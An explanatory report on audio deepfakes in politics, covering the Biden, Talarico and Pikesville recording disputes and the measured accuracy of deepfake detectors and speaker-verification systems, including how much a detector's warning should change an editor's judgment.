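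None of the five experiments tested audio alone, although the statement blaming opponents was modelled partly on a denial of audio recordings. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" even though experts had confirmed them. Audio contains more evidence than a transcript, because listeners can recognise the voice and hear the tone, but less than video, which can also show the face, the room and anybody else present. The dividend for audio may therefore lie between those for text and video, but that is a guess. The videos also had sound, so the experiments do not show whether the picture or the voice made them difficult to deny. An experiment that presented the same scandal as a transcript, a sound recording and a video would answer this.

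Grohmann and colleagues have since found clear evidence that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. The claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

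That effect looks far larger than anything Schiff and colleagues found, but the two results are hard to compare. Grohmann and colleagues compared denial with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk, and had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In their analysis, belief that the video was fake accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points, so most of the advantage may have come from not confessing. They also chose politicians whom German participants were unlikely to know, whereas half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to respondents. Voters who have already seen a clip on the news may be harder to convince that it is fake. The experiment weakens the claim that real video is safe from denial, but it does not establish how much a politician gains by calling a real video a deepfake instead of saying nothing.

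### A faked test of Joe Biden's real voice

Other people can also cast doubt on a real recording, against the speaker's interests. In July 2024 President Biden withdrew from the presidential race a few days after going into quarantine with COVID-19, and rumours spread online that he was dead. When he then phoned in to an event with Vice President Kamala Harris, a video on X purported to show that the White House had faked his voice with ElevenLabs' cloning software.

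The video showed a faked test of the call on ElevenLabs' own classifier, a free tool that estimates whether a clip came from the company's software. The result on the screen was "very likely". Farid explains in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024) that ElevenLabs confirmed the user had not uploaded Biden's call. Farid ran the real audio through the same classifier and through a model from his own company, GetReal Labs, and neither found signs of synthesis. He also heard no obvious flaws in almost four minutes of speech. The video had reached millions of views by the time anyone exposed the trick.

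Whoever made the video needed only a picture of a test result, not a cloned voice or a way to beat a detector, because few viewers would repeat the test. The person who shared the clip attributed to Karen Bass in 2026 similarly cited software to vouch for a recording. Farid's check was stronger because he named the tools and tested the actual file. The second tool mattered because ElevenLabs' classifier checks only for the company's own output and could not have ruled out a clone made with another service.

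Biden's case differs from the experiments because he wanted people to believe the recording. Schiff and colleagues warn that public figures who truthfully deny a deepfake may get no "truth-teller's dividend", and those who defend a real recording may do no better. A White House statement that the call was genuine could not have persuaded people who already thought the White House had faked it.

### The Talarico recording

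James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, did not appear in public between 30 September and 9 October 2026. His campaign said he had the flu. On 11 October the influencer Nick Sortor posted 47 seconds of a telephone call and claimed it proved that Talarico had been a patient at the Lindner Center of Hope, a psychiatric hospital in Ohio. In the transcript in Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim* (2026), a man asks about Talarico, and a woman who says she is at the hospital replies, "Looks like he was just discharged this evening." The hospital said the same day that it had never treated him. Talarico wrote that he had never been to Ohio, and his campaign called the claim a lie.

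The full call lasted six minutes and 40 seconds and gives a different impression. The caller was Rhein Amacher, who says he worked on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026) reports that Amacher admitted posing as a cousin named Tim and making up a patient code. *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call* (Vespa, 2026) reproduces an account by the Texas outlet Current Revolt, in which the employee first failed to find the name, then searched a computer and reported that nobody by that name was in the building or had left in the past four days. Ten seconds later, according to the account, she said he had just been discharged. Sortor's clip came from the end of the call and left out the search.

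The date does not fit either. Amacher said that "this evening" meant Saturday 10 October, but Talarico had met voters at a festival in Austin the day before and went to a concert in Dallas that night. The New York Times also reviewed security camera images of him at home. The images stayed private, which Just Mindy (2026) mocked in *NYT*, an article on the conservative site Twitchy. Images that the public cannot see can only persuade people who trust the newspaper.

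In the podcast summary *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't*, Saul (2026) asks whether this was "the AI election deception incident we've been waiting for". The available evidence suggests it was not. Amacher says he made the call, and in its statement the hospital denied treating Talarico but did not deny taking the call. News accounts describe no forensic test, so nobody has ruled out a synthetic voice. But a real employee could also have made a false claim by misreading a record, confusing two patients or speaking carelessly to a persistent caller.

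An authentic recording can contain a false statement, and a cloned voice can say something true, as the synthetic Chuck Schumer did when it repeated something he had really said. Someone who was 95% sure that the Talarico call was real, but only 60% sure that the employee had the right record, should have put the chance that Talarico had been a patient at not much more than 57%, even before checking his whereabouts. Amacher later insisted that he "never lied", according to Raw Story's *'Lawyer up'* (2026), but the employee could have been wrong even if Amacher repeated the employee's words faithfully.

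A detector could have helped only to establish whether the recording was AI-generated. If it was genuine, a correct verdict would have made the rumour more believable, because many people would have taken "not AI" to mean "true". The full call and the dates did far more to discredit the rumour, but they took longer to reach people than the 47-second clip, which other posts helped spread. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reports an analysis that found 605 copied or nearly identical posts repeating the claim, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them.

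## How well software detects cloned voices

A detector could have shown voters whether the woman in the Talarico recording was a real person, if it worked on telephone audio. Detectors' accuracy varies widely from test to test. Müller and Choong ran software on clips from their listening game, and it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Another team tried eleven detectors on speech from social media and found equal error rates between 40% and 50%, little or no better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from the recordings that developers use to train a detector.

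### From a recording to a score

A detector first puts the recording into a standard form. In *ML-ITW*, the comparison of eleven detectors, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) merged each clip into one channel, sampled it 16,000 times a second and kept 64,600 samples, or about four seconds. They cut longer clips to that length and repeated shorter ones, because padding them with silence could have biased the result.

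Next, a large pretrained model turns the waveform into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each short stretch of sound. Developers train a model such as XLS-R on recordings in many languages by hiding parts of the speech and having the model identify what is missing. This training uses no labelled fakes, but the features reflect how speech normally sounds and changes from moment to moment.

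A second and usually much smaller network, the classifier, learns to separate real speech from fake. It produces a number *u* for each clip *x*, and the formula *s(x)* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) converts *u* into a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the classifier on labelled clips, adjusting it to reduce a penalty of −log *s(x)* for a fake clip and −log(1 − *s(x)*) for a real one. The penalty is about 0.1 for a fake that scores 0.9 and 2.3 for one that scores 0.1, so confident mistakes change the classifier most. The software labels a new recording by comparing its score with the threshold τ.

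A classifier learns from a particular mixture of real and fake clips, which may be nothing like the recordings that users submit, so a score of 0.99 does not mean that a clip has a 99% chance of being fake. ASVspoof 2019 has long been the standard laboratory collection. Its main training set has 22,800 fake clips and only 2,580 real ones (Shahriar, 2026, *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning*).

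Choosing the threshold is also harder in practice than in a test. Researchers usually calculate the equal error rate afterwards, when they know which clips were fake, but a newsroom has to choose its threshold in advance. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) applied preset thresholds to internet recordings of celebrities. In one case the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of warnings that are correct, fell from 91.35% to 64.65%.

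### Cues learned by accident

A detector trained on real and fake clips can learn any difference between them, including differences that have nothing to do with synthesis. If the real clips come from a radio archive and the fakes come straight from a generator, the detector can do well by recognising the archive's compression. If the generator leaves less silence before the first word, the detector can use the length of that silence just as well. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) names silence, bitrate and spoken content as cues that detectors often rely on.

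A test will not expose this fault if its makers prepared their clips the same way as the training data. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which benchmarks encourage ever more complex detectors. If the benchmarks don't resemble real deepfakes, those detectors may be solving the wrong problem.

Gris and colleagues tested how ordinary audio processing affects the detection of fakes, using genuine speeches from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The best of their three detectors labelled 94.8% of the genuine speeches fake after they were converted to the compressed format OGG and back. The figure for MP3 was 18.7%. The detector also flagged 98.9% of the genuine speeches that the researchers had cleaned up with Resemble Enhance. That program alters the sound with a neural network, so the flags were partly justified, even though the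 deputies had really said the words. A newsroom could cause a similar false alarm by cleaning up a muffled leaked recording before testing it.

Noise can also hide a fake. When Gris and colleagues added background chatter with a tenth of the power of the speech, the detector missed 22.2% of the fakes it had previously caught.

### Laboratory speech and speech from the internet

Li and colleagues ran the same eleven detectors on three collections, so their results are unusually easy to compare. The table gives equal error rates for four of the detectors.

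| Detector | ASVspoof 2019, laboratory | In-the-Wild, 2022 | ML-ITW, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, working directly from the waveform | 1.89% | 52.13% | 41.85% |
| AASIST with XLS-R features | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ML_SSLFG, also with pretrained features | 0.45% | 5.06% | 40.49% |
| ALLM4ADD, a language model that accepts audio | 0.43% | 26.99% | 43.70% |

In 2022, the In-the-Wild dataset showed that detectors with nearly perfect laboratory results could fail on clips from the internet. The dataset is entirely in English, and Shahriar describes it as 31,779 clips of 58 public figures, with 20.8 hours of real speech and 17.2 hours of fake speech. Its fakes are now at least four years old, and detectors can identify most of them. Shahriar's own detector, which is tiny by current standards, reached an equal error rate of 4.81% after training on other speakers from the same dataset.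 A low error rate on In-the-Wild is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a clone made in 2026.

ML-ITW is a harder and more recent test. It contains 28.4 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages, taken from seven platforms and divided into 18,168 real and 6,361 fake segments. Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if the video included a statement that AI had made the audio, or if the words clearly contradicted the speaker's known identity or views. They checked clips in the second group against verified speeches and left out doubtful cases. Nine of the eleven detectors had equal error rates below 8% in the laboratory, but none got below 40% on ML-ITW.

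Better training data greatly reduced errors in one test. Li and colleagues trained one detector design, AASIST with XLS-R features, on eight different collections. Its equal error rate on ML-ITW fell from 49.40% with ASVspoof 2019 to 27.65% with SpoofCeleb, a more varied collection. At that threshold, the detector would still misclassify more than a quarter of real clips as fake.

The results by language suggest that some detectors were responding to something other than synthesis. ML_SSLFG had an equal error rate of 1.39% in Hebrew and 80.42% in French. A rate far above 50% means that the detector tended to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes, so reversing its verdicts would have made them more accurate. Some languages had few clips, so the individual figures are unreliable.

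ML-ITW may still make detection look harder than it is. Its segments average only about four seconds, and software could do better by combining scores across a longer recording. Some clips may be mislabeled because fakes were selected by their content. The share of fakes also varied widely by platform. It was 86% for Douyin segments but only 8% for YouTube segments, so a detector that reacted to a platform's compression could have scored higher or lower as a result. Li and colleagues tested research systems, not commercial products.

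Other tests support this, though not always as strongly. *Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)* (Gao, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 detectors on clones of public figures with added noise and deliberate interference, and found that detectors trained on existing collections lost 43% of their performance. Commercial products have done better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detection company's report on its own product, cites a test in which the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time on audio that circulated in 2024.

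Telephone calls also make detection harder. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes how a fraudster plays the clone into the phone through a loudspeaker, or feeds it in directly, and the telephone network then transmits it. Each stage can distort the signal in ways that are absent from clean training data. Re-recording alone can defeat a detector. In the EchoFake test, which *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* also cites, researchers re-recorded real and fake speech played through loudspeakers, and their baseline detectors had equal error rates between 38% and 56%.

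### Real fraud as test and training material

*Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) reports that detectors trained on standard benchmarks performed poorly on fraudulent advertisements, which the researchers collected to avoid using artificial test material. Their main set has 352 verified fraudulent videos and 590 real clips, with 12.5 hours of synthetic and 19.3 hours of real audio from 327 people. They tested five detector designs, including AASIST, with several kinds of speech features.

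The researchers then added noise, compression and other distortions to the training clips, which improved detection only modestly. Adding real fraudulent recordings to the training data improved it significantly. The people in the test clips did not appear in the training clips, so the detectors had not simply memorised particular voices. But fraudsters may use the same software in many advertisements, so the gain may not carry over to impostors who use different software.

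*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that more data cannot solve the problem. Speech recognition improves with data because human speech has a stable structure across settings. A deepfake detector relies on whatever differences remain between real and synthetic speech, and those vary between generators and change over time. Attackers also look for a detector's weakest point, so its average performance is a poor measure of security. The gains from SpoofCeleb and the fraud recordings show that new data does help, at least for a while. The argument about attackers is harder to answer, since an impostor can test a clone on a public detector and send it only if it passes.

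### Brazilian deputies and altered speeches

The study by Gris and colleagues is the closest of these tests to political debate. They took 2,000 genuine utterances, half of them by women, from the sound archive of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The 40 speakers covered all five of the country's regions. The researchers then made 36,000 fakes: 10,000 with text-to-speech, 10,000 with voice conversion and 16,000 by replacing only some of the words. They tested three detectors on these recordings.

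| Detector | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 2019 | Equal error rate in Brazil | Real speeches flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83% | 49.6% | 90.0% | 9.3% |
| AASIST-L, a smaller version | 0.99% | 53.9% | 94.5% | 4.5% |
| DF-Arena-1B | 1.14% | 33.8% | 42.0% | 25.4% |

AASIST-L classified 90.8% of the clips correctly, but it labelled nearly all of them fake. Because 94.7% of the clips were fake, labelling every one fake would have been more accurate.

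DF-Arena-1B, a far larger detector trained on speech in many languages, was the best of the three, but its performance depended on the cloning system. It caught every fake from three of the five text-to-speech systems, 60.9% of those from VoxCPM2 and 48.2% of those from Qwen3-TTS. Differences between men and women, or between regions, were under three percentage points.

Small edits were even harder to detect. Gris and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, choose a minimal change that would alter the political or factual meaning of a speech, such as turning "approved" into "rejected", 15% into 51%, or adding "not". A speech generator then regenerated only those words to fit the surrounding audio. DF-Arena-1B flagged 9.5% of the altered speeches, partly because it examines only the first four seconds of a recording. When the researchers had it scan the whole speech in overlapping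 sections, it still flagged only 16.0%.

The detector flagged 42.0% of the untouched speeches. If it used the same threshold for the falsified speeches, it flagged the untouched ones more than four times as often. The most likely explanation is that it was reacting to how the researchers had processed the files.

If a detector scans a whole speech and judges it by its highest-scoring section, each section of a genuine speech is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 independent sections and a 5% false alarm rate per section, it would wrongly flag 64% of genuine speeches. But a detector that averages the section scores may miss a single false word. According to Gris and colleagues, Gajewska's team found partial edits in 14.5% of real fraud cases.

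### The October 2026 Podonos leaderboard

Commercial developers advertise much better results. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* says that every vendor reports around 99% accuracy, but that each controls its own test set and threshold. Podonos therefore runs a public leaderboard on which all systems classify the same clips and only Podonos has the correct labels.

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) is the fullest account of the October release. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work for Neural Defend, whose two ARCAS detectors shared first place among 28 systems. The test has 4,524 short English clips in six file formats. Half are real, and half come from about 25 text-to-speech and cloning systems. The table shows selected results at each system's default threshold.

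| System | Accuracy | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed | Who ran the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Vendor |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | Vendor |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | Vendor |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | Vendor |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | Podonos |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | Podonos |
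| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% | Podonos |

Reality Defender also gave no verdict on 17.2% of the clips, including all those under 1.5 seconds, and its figures cover only the rest. Its errors were nearly all false alarms, while Hive's were mostly missed fakes. Either tool could suit some purpose, but a newsroom that compared only their accuracy would not see this difference.

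The leading results in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* are based on predictions submitted by the vendors. Each vendor runs its detector on the public clips and emails the answers to Podonos, which calculates the accuracy and error rates. This procedure does not prove that the product on sale produced the answers. Vendors also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so poor results may never appear. These weaknesses are not evidence that any vendor cheated. Podonos itself ran only three of the commercial systems, and their accuracy ranged from 71% to 98%.

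The choice of real speech matters more for political recordings. The test takes its real speech from three well-known public collections, mostly of people reading aloud. Developers often train on these collections, so a detector could score well partly by recognising them. The test contains no parliamentary debates or secret recordings from a restaurant. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the clips but has not published results for them. Selvarajan and colleagues answer that ARCAS 290M also did well on ten public benchmarks, with an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, but these results also come from the vendor's own testing.

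The best detectors on the leaderboard can now recognise clean English clips from many current cloning systems almost perfectly, so results for old research detectors can't be assumed to apply to every product on the market. It is unknown whether the leading products would do as well on ML-ITW or on altered Brazilian speeches.

### How many warnings are correct

When only one recording in 100 is fake, a detector with a 10% error rate gives mostly false warnings, as the earlier example showed. Halving the error rate still leaves most warnings false. If a newsroom screens 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, a detector with a 5% error rate on both real and fake clips catches 95 fakes and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 16% of its warnings are correct.

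If half of the clips are fake, the same detector catches 4,750 fakes and raises 250 false alarms, so 95% of its warnings are correct. However, the clips it clears are more likely to be fake than in the first case, at 250 of 5,000 compared with 5 of 9,410.

In general, if a share *π* of the clips is fake, and the detector flags a share *h* of the fakes and a share *f* of the real clips, the share of its warnings that are correct is *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*). Equivalently, a warning multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by *h*/*f*, which is 19 for the 95% detector. The next table applies the formula to error rates from the tests above.

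| Detector and test | Correct warnings if 1 clip in 100 is fake | Correct warnings if half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on each kind | 16% | 95% |
| ARCAS 290M on the Podonos clips | About 91% | 99.9% |
| Pindrop on the Podonos clips | 14% | 94% |
| DF-Arena-1B on Brazilian speeches | 2% | 64% |

Nobody knows the right value of *π* for a particular recording. It should be low for routine voicemails to a press office and much higher for a scandalous clip that an anonymous account posts two days before a vote. The detector's error rates are also uncertain, because they were measured on test recordings that may not resemble the one in question. For DF-Arena-1B on Brazilian speeches, *h*/*f* is only about 1.8, so a warning should change an editor's judgment very little.

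A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a flag from both multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 361. Even if only one clip in 100 is fake, a clip that both flag has a 78% chance of being fake. But two detectors trained on similar recordings may fail on the same clips, in which case the second adds little.

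### The Pikesville school recording

In January 2024 a recording spread online of what sounded like Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert denied making them. He received threats, police guarded his home and the school district put him on leave. Several experts examined the recording and disagreed about whether AI had produced it.

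Siwei Lyu, director of a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, ran five detectors for The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Four classified the voice as AI-generated with 99% certainty, and the fifth with 74%. Reality Defender also called it AI-generated and thought somebody had re-recorded it from a loudspeaker to disguise this. Farid was more cautious, calling AI generation "likely—but not certain" in Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*.

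Pindrop reached the opposite conclusion, that somebody had doctored real speech. Rahul Sood, its chief product officer, reported 97% confidence that the speech was not AI-generated. The company's software classified eight of eleven segments as live and three as indeterminate, and found a close match between the voice and a genuine 2018 speech by Eiswert.

The prosecution's evidence was not consistent either. According to charging documents quoted by Fortune (2024), a professor at the University of Colorado Denver found "traces of AI-generated content" and background noise added later. But Berman writes in *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* that Catalin Grigoras, an audio forensics specialist at the University of Colorado, submitted a report to the court that found "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". Grigoras testified that the added noise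 covered small details that could have identified AI. He had only copies from the internet, because nobody had obtained the original file.

The examiners agreed that somebody had edited the recording. Farid found signs of splicing at five points, Pindrop found six very short silences, and Grigoras found six major breaks in the signal and 44 seconds of speech without a breath. Lyu's 99% and Pindrop's 97% on the question of AI cannot both have been reliable for this recording. Lyu's five verdicts were also not fully independent, because his laboratory had created three of the tools. Lyu said that such an analysis needs other evidence alongside it.

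*Welcome to Fakesville* (Kushner, 2024) describes how ordinary detective work supplied that evidence. The vice-principal whom the voice seemed to be addressing told a detective that the conversation had never happened. Staff had first received the file from an unfamiliar Gmail account. The detective subpoenaed the account's records and traced it to a phone registered to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, and to an internet address connected with his grandmother. The school's network records showed that Darien had searched for AI tools in the weeks before the recording appeared. He also had a motive, because Eiswert was investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had arranged for his roommate.

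In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, acknowledging the evidence without directly admitting guilt. Newsday reports that he was sentenced to four months in jail. According to Berman, the sentencing judge said it was clear that Eiswert "did not make that recording". The judge at an earlier hearing had left it to the jury to decide whether AI or a human editor had assembled the speech, and said the answer did not really matter.

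The authorities cleared Eiswert without settling that technical dispute, but they took three months to do so publicly, which would be too long for a candidate with two days left before an election.

### What a score allows a newsroom or legislature to say

A high score from a detector means that a recording resembles the fakes in the detector's training data more than it resembles the real speech. That is a good reason to delay publication and investigate. Before calling the recording fake, an editor needs the detector's error rates on material in the same language, file format and type of recording, at the threshold the newsroom is using. Without those rates, the editor can fairly say only that the tool flagged the recording.

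A low score is even weaker evidence that a recording is authentic. The detector may handle the cloning system badly, or somebody may have changed one word in a real speech. A low score also does not show that the voice belongs to the person named, which is a task for speaker verification, or that what the speaker says is true.

A newsroom that reports a detection score should give the tool's name and version, the file tested, the threshold and the known error rates. It should test the earliest copy it can get, before anyone cleans it up or converts it. If two tools disagree, it should report both results, because readers could not tell if it had picked the one that suited the story.

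A legislature can use a detector to decide which messages to check first. When screening voicemails from the public, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag one in 20 genuine callers, so staff should call flagged callers back rather than delete their messages. A committee judging a single recording should hear from independent examiners and ask for the original file. It should not write a fixed detector score into law as proof, because the same score can mean something different once new cloning systems appear.

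Farid asked who recorded the Pikesville clip, where and when they recorded it, and who leaked it. Reporters can ask the same questions about any disputed recording before a detector returns a result. If the person offering the recording refuses to answer, a low detector score is not enough to make it safe to publish.

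## Whether speaker verification can confirm who is talking

Speaker verification tests whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech could not confirm this, because a human mimic produces real speech. Banks and call centres use verification to check customers, and a government could use it to check a message from a foreign minister. But developers build cloning software to produce the resemblance that verification measures.

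### Enrolment, similarity and the threshold

The process starts with enrolment. As Gerstner (2026) explains in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, the software converts known recordings of a person into an embedding, which serves as the reference for that voice. Several recordings make a steadier reference than one, so the system in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) averages the embeddings of a speaker's enrolment clips. When a new recording arrives under that person's name, the software computes the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference. For a reference *e* and a test embedding *t*, each with *n* numbers,

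similarity = (*e*₁*t*₁ + *e*₂*t*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*t*ₙ) / (|*e*| × |*t*|),

where |*e*| is the length of *e*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The software accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches the chosen threshold.

The embeddings in this invented example have three numbers each, though real ones often have a few hundred. The reference is (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3. The test embeddings below also have a length of 3, so each similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by 9. The threshold is 0.45, which Saygili and colleagues chose for checking customers.

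| New recording | Embedding | Sum of products | Similarity | Result at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same speaker | (2, −1, 2) | 7 | 0.78 | Accept |
| Another person | (2, 1, −2) | 1 | 0.11 | Reject |
| A clone of the speaker | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.67 | Accept |

Two genuine recordings of one speaker typically have a similarity score between 0.6 and 0.8, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's clones averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, so the ranges overlap. A threshold of 0.7 would stop a clone with an average score in that range, but it would also turn away many genuine callers.

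### Why clones pass

Engineers usually train a verifier on real speech from thousands of people, so it learns to distinguish one voice from another but not real speech from synthetic speech. A clone resembles the target's voice far more closely than another person's voice does, so a threshold that rejects nearly all other people may accept the clone. The close match Pindrop found in the Pikesville case therefore could not rule out a good clone of the principal's voice.

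Hong and colleagues measured how often cloned speech passes speaker verification. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, and set the verifier's threshold to accept one in 10,000 recordings of other people. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones from a voice conversion system, and 56.2% and 82.7% of those from two text-to-speech systems. The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the team tested a research model it had trained itself, so the results do not measure the security of any bank's product. They are still a bad sign for officials, since almost any minister has 20 minutes of speech online.

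The main public test of the problem is ASVspoof 5, a research competition (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024). It uses recordings from about 1,900 speakers and includes 32 kinds of attack. Contributors tuned many of the clones against a stand-in verifier and stand-in detectors, as a determined attacker might. Some clones also went through filters that make them harder to detect or more like the target. The organisers' own verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% against ordinary impostors and much higher rates against clones.

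### Counting the joint errors

A system for use against clones should accept only the genuine speaker and reject both other people and synthetic speech. It can therefore make three kinds of error, and a single equal error rate cannot show how they trade off. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed adding them up as a weighted cost. With the weights used in ASVspoof 5, the formula is

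a-DCF = 1.58 × (share of genuine attempts rejected) + 0.16 × (share of other people accepted) + 0.84 × (share of clones accepted).

The a-DCF's weights assume that about 94% of attempts are genuine, 1% come from other people and 5% are clones, and that a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. Accepting everybody would give an a-DCF of 1, and lower values are better. A system that rejects 5% of genuine attempts and accepts 2% of other people and 10% of clones would get about 0.17. An older measure required separate scores from a verifier and a detector, but the a-DCF needs only one score and one threshold (Kurnaz and Mishra, 2024, *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification*), so it can compare systems of any design.

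The formula also gives a rough estimate of the share of clones the organisers' verifier accepted. The verifier's cost was 0.687 at the best threshold, so it was at least that high at every other threshold. At the threshold where the verifier's error rate on real speech was 5% for each kind of error, those errors contributed only about 0.09 to the cost. Clones must have contributed at least the remaining 0.60, which means the verifier accepted roughly 70% of them or more.

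| System | a-DCF on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| Accepting everybody | 1 |
| The organisers' verifier alone, 2024 | 0.687 |
| Best 2024 entry using only the supplied data | 0.281 |
| Best 2024 entry using outside data or models | 0.076 |

Combining verification with detection clearly helped, since all the top entries did it. But these error scores, like equal error rates, assume the threshold that works best on the test recordings. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) later evaluated 53 teams in a paper also titled *ASVspoof 5*. They report that performance fell when clones had gone through adversarial filters or when neural networks had compressed the audio.

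The weights may also suit a bank better than a foreign ministry, since acting on a request from someone impersonating a minister could do far more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a real one. If a wrong acceptance were treated as 100 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the weight on rejected genuine attempts would fall from 1.58 to 0.16 and the other two would stay the same. The ministry should then choose a much stricter threshold, and perhaps a different system.

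### Combining verification with detection

The simplest combination runs a detector first and a verifier second, and accepts a recording only if it passes both. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, with a detector trained on the SpoofCeleb collection. Its a-DCF, a measure of error, was 0.046 on new recordings from that collection but 0.409 on a different one, ASVspoof 5. The design cannot make up for a detector that misses unfamiliar clones, because only the verifier is then left to reject them.

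Nine months later, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.092 on ASVspoof 5. Its system uses one large pretrained speech model for both tasks and adds a small trainable part for each. The system converts the similarity to a number between 0 and 1 with the same S-shaped formula that detectors use, then multiplies it by the estimated probability that the speech is real.

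In the three-number example, suppose the detector gives both real recordings a 98% chance of being real and the clone a 5% chance. The final scores are 0.67 for the genuine speaker, 0.52 for the other person and 0.03 for the clone, so a threshold of 0.6 accepts only the genuine speaker. If the detector mistakenly gives the clone 98% too, the clone's score rises to 0.65 and it passes.

On ASVspoof 5, the verifier had an equal error rate of 4.27%, the detector 3.60% and the combined system 5.23%. The detector's rate ranged from 0.48% for one kind of attack to 7.74% for another, though both used ready-made cloning systems. Unlike the January system, this one had trained on ASVspoof 5's own training data, with the test's seven kinds of audio compression added. Much of the improvement may come from that preparation, and an impostor's call may come through software the developers did not anticipate.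 *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) describes a similar problem with a system whose two parts were trained jointly. Its performance was notably lower on a competition's final test set, possibly because the conditions were harder or new.

Making a system stricter about clones can make it worse at telling people apart. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, compared simple score combination with joint training on ASVspoof 5. Joint training reduced the equal error rate for clones from 11.9% to 7.6% but raised the rate for other speakers from 4.2% to 8.0%. This reflects their choice to penalize accepting a clone twice as heavily as accepting another person. For a head of government this may be a good trade-off, since a stranger talking in their own voice would hardly fool the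 staff.

### Methods for one well-known person

General detectors have to work for every speaker, but a method built for one public figure can use what is distinctive about that person's speech. Some of these methods need only recordings of the target's real speech, and classify a recording as fake if it doesn't match them (Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, 2025, *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*). In principle, developers do not have to retrain such methods whenever a new cloning system appears.

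*Profiling the Voice* (2026) describes a method that models how a person habitually pronounces each phoneme, the basic unit of speech sound. Software first marks where each phoneme begins and ends in the reference recordings, then builds a statistical model of the person's usual range for each one. It gives the most weight to the 12 phonemes the person pronounces most consistently. A new recording scores well if its phonemes fall within those ranges. Pronunciation makes up 80% of the final score, and overall voice similarity makes up the other 20%.

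The profile reduced the equal error rate from 13.97% to 7.24% on English public figures and from 21.13% to 11.37% on ten Mandarin speakers, compared with the same speech features without a profile. The reference was 1% of each person's genuine clips. The Mandarin speakers averaged about 34 reference clips each, or four minutes of speech, though the least recorded person had about three. The speech features came from a model that had already been trained on fakes, so the method is not wholly independent of known cloning systems. Its errors are too frequent for automatic decisions, but it can show an examiner which sounds failed to match, which is more useful in a dispute than a score alone.

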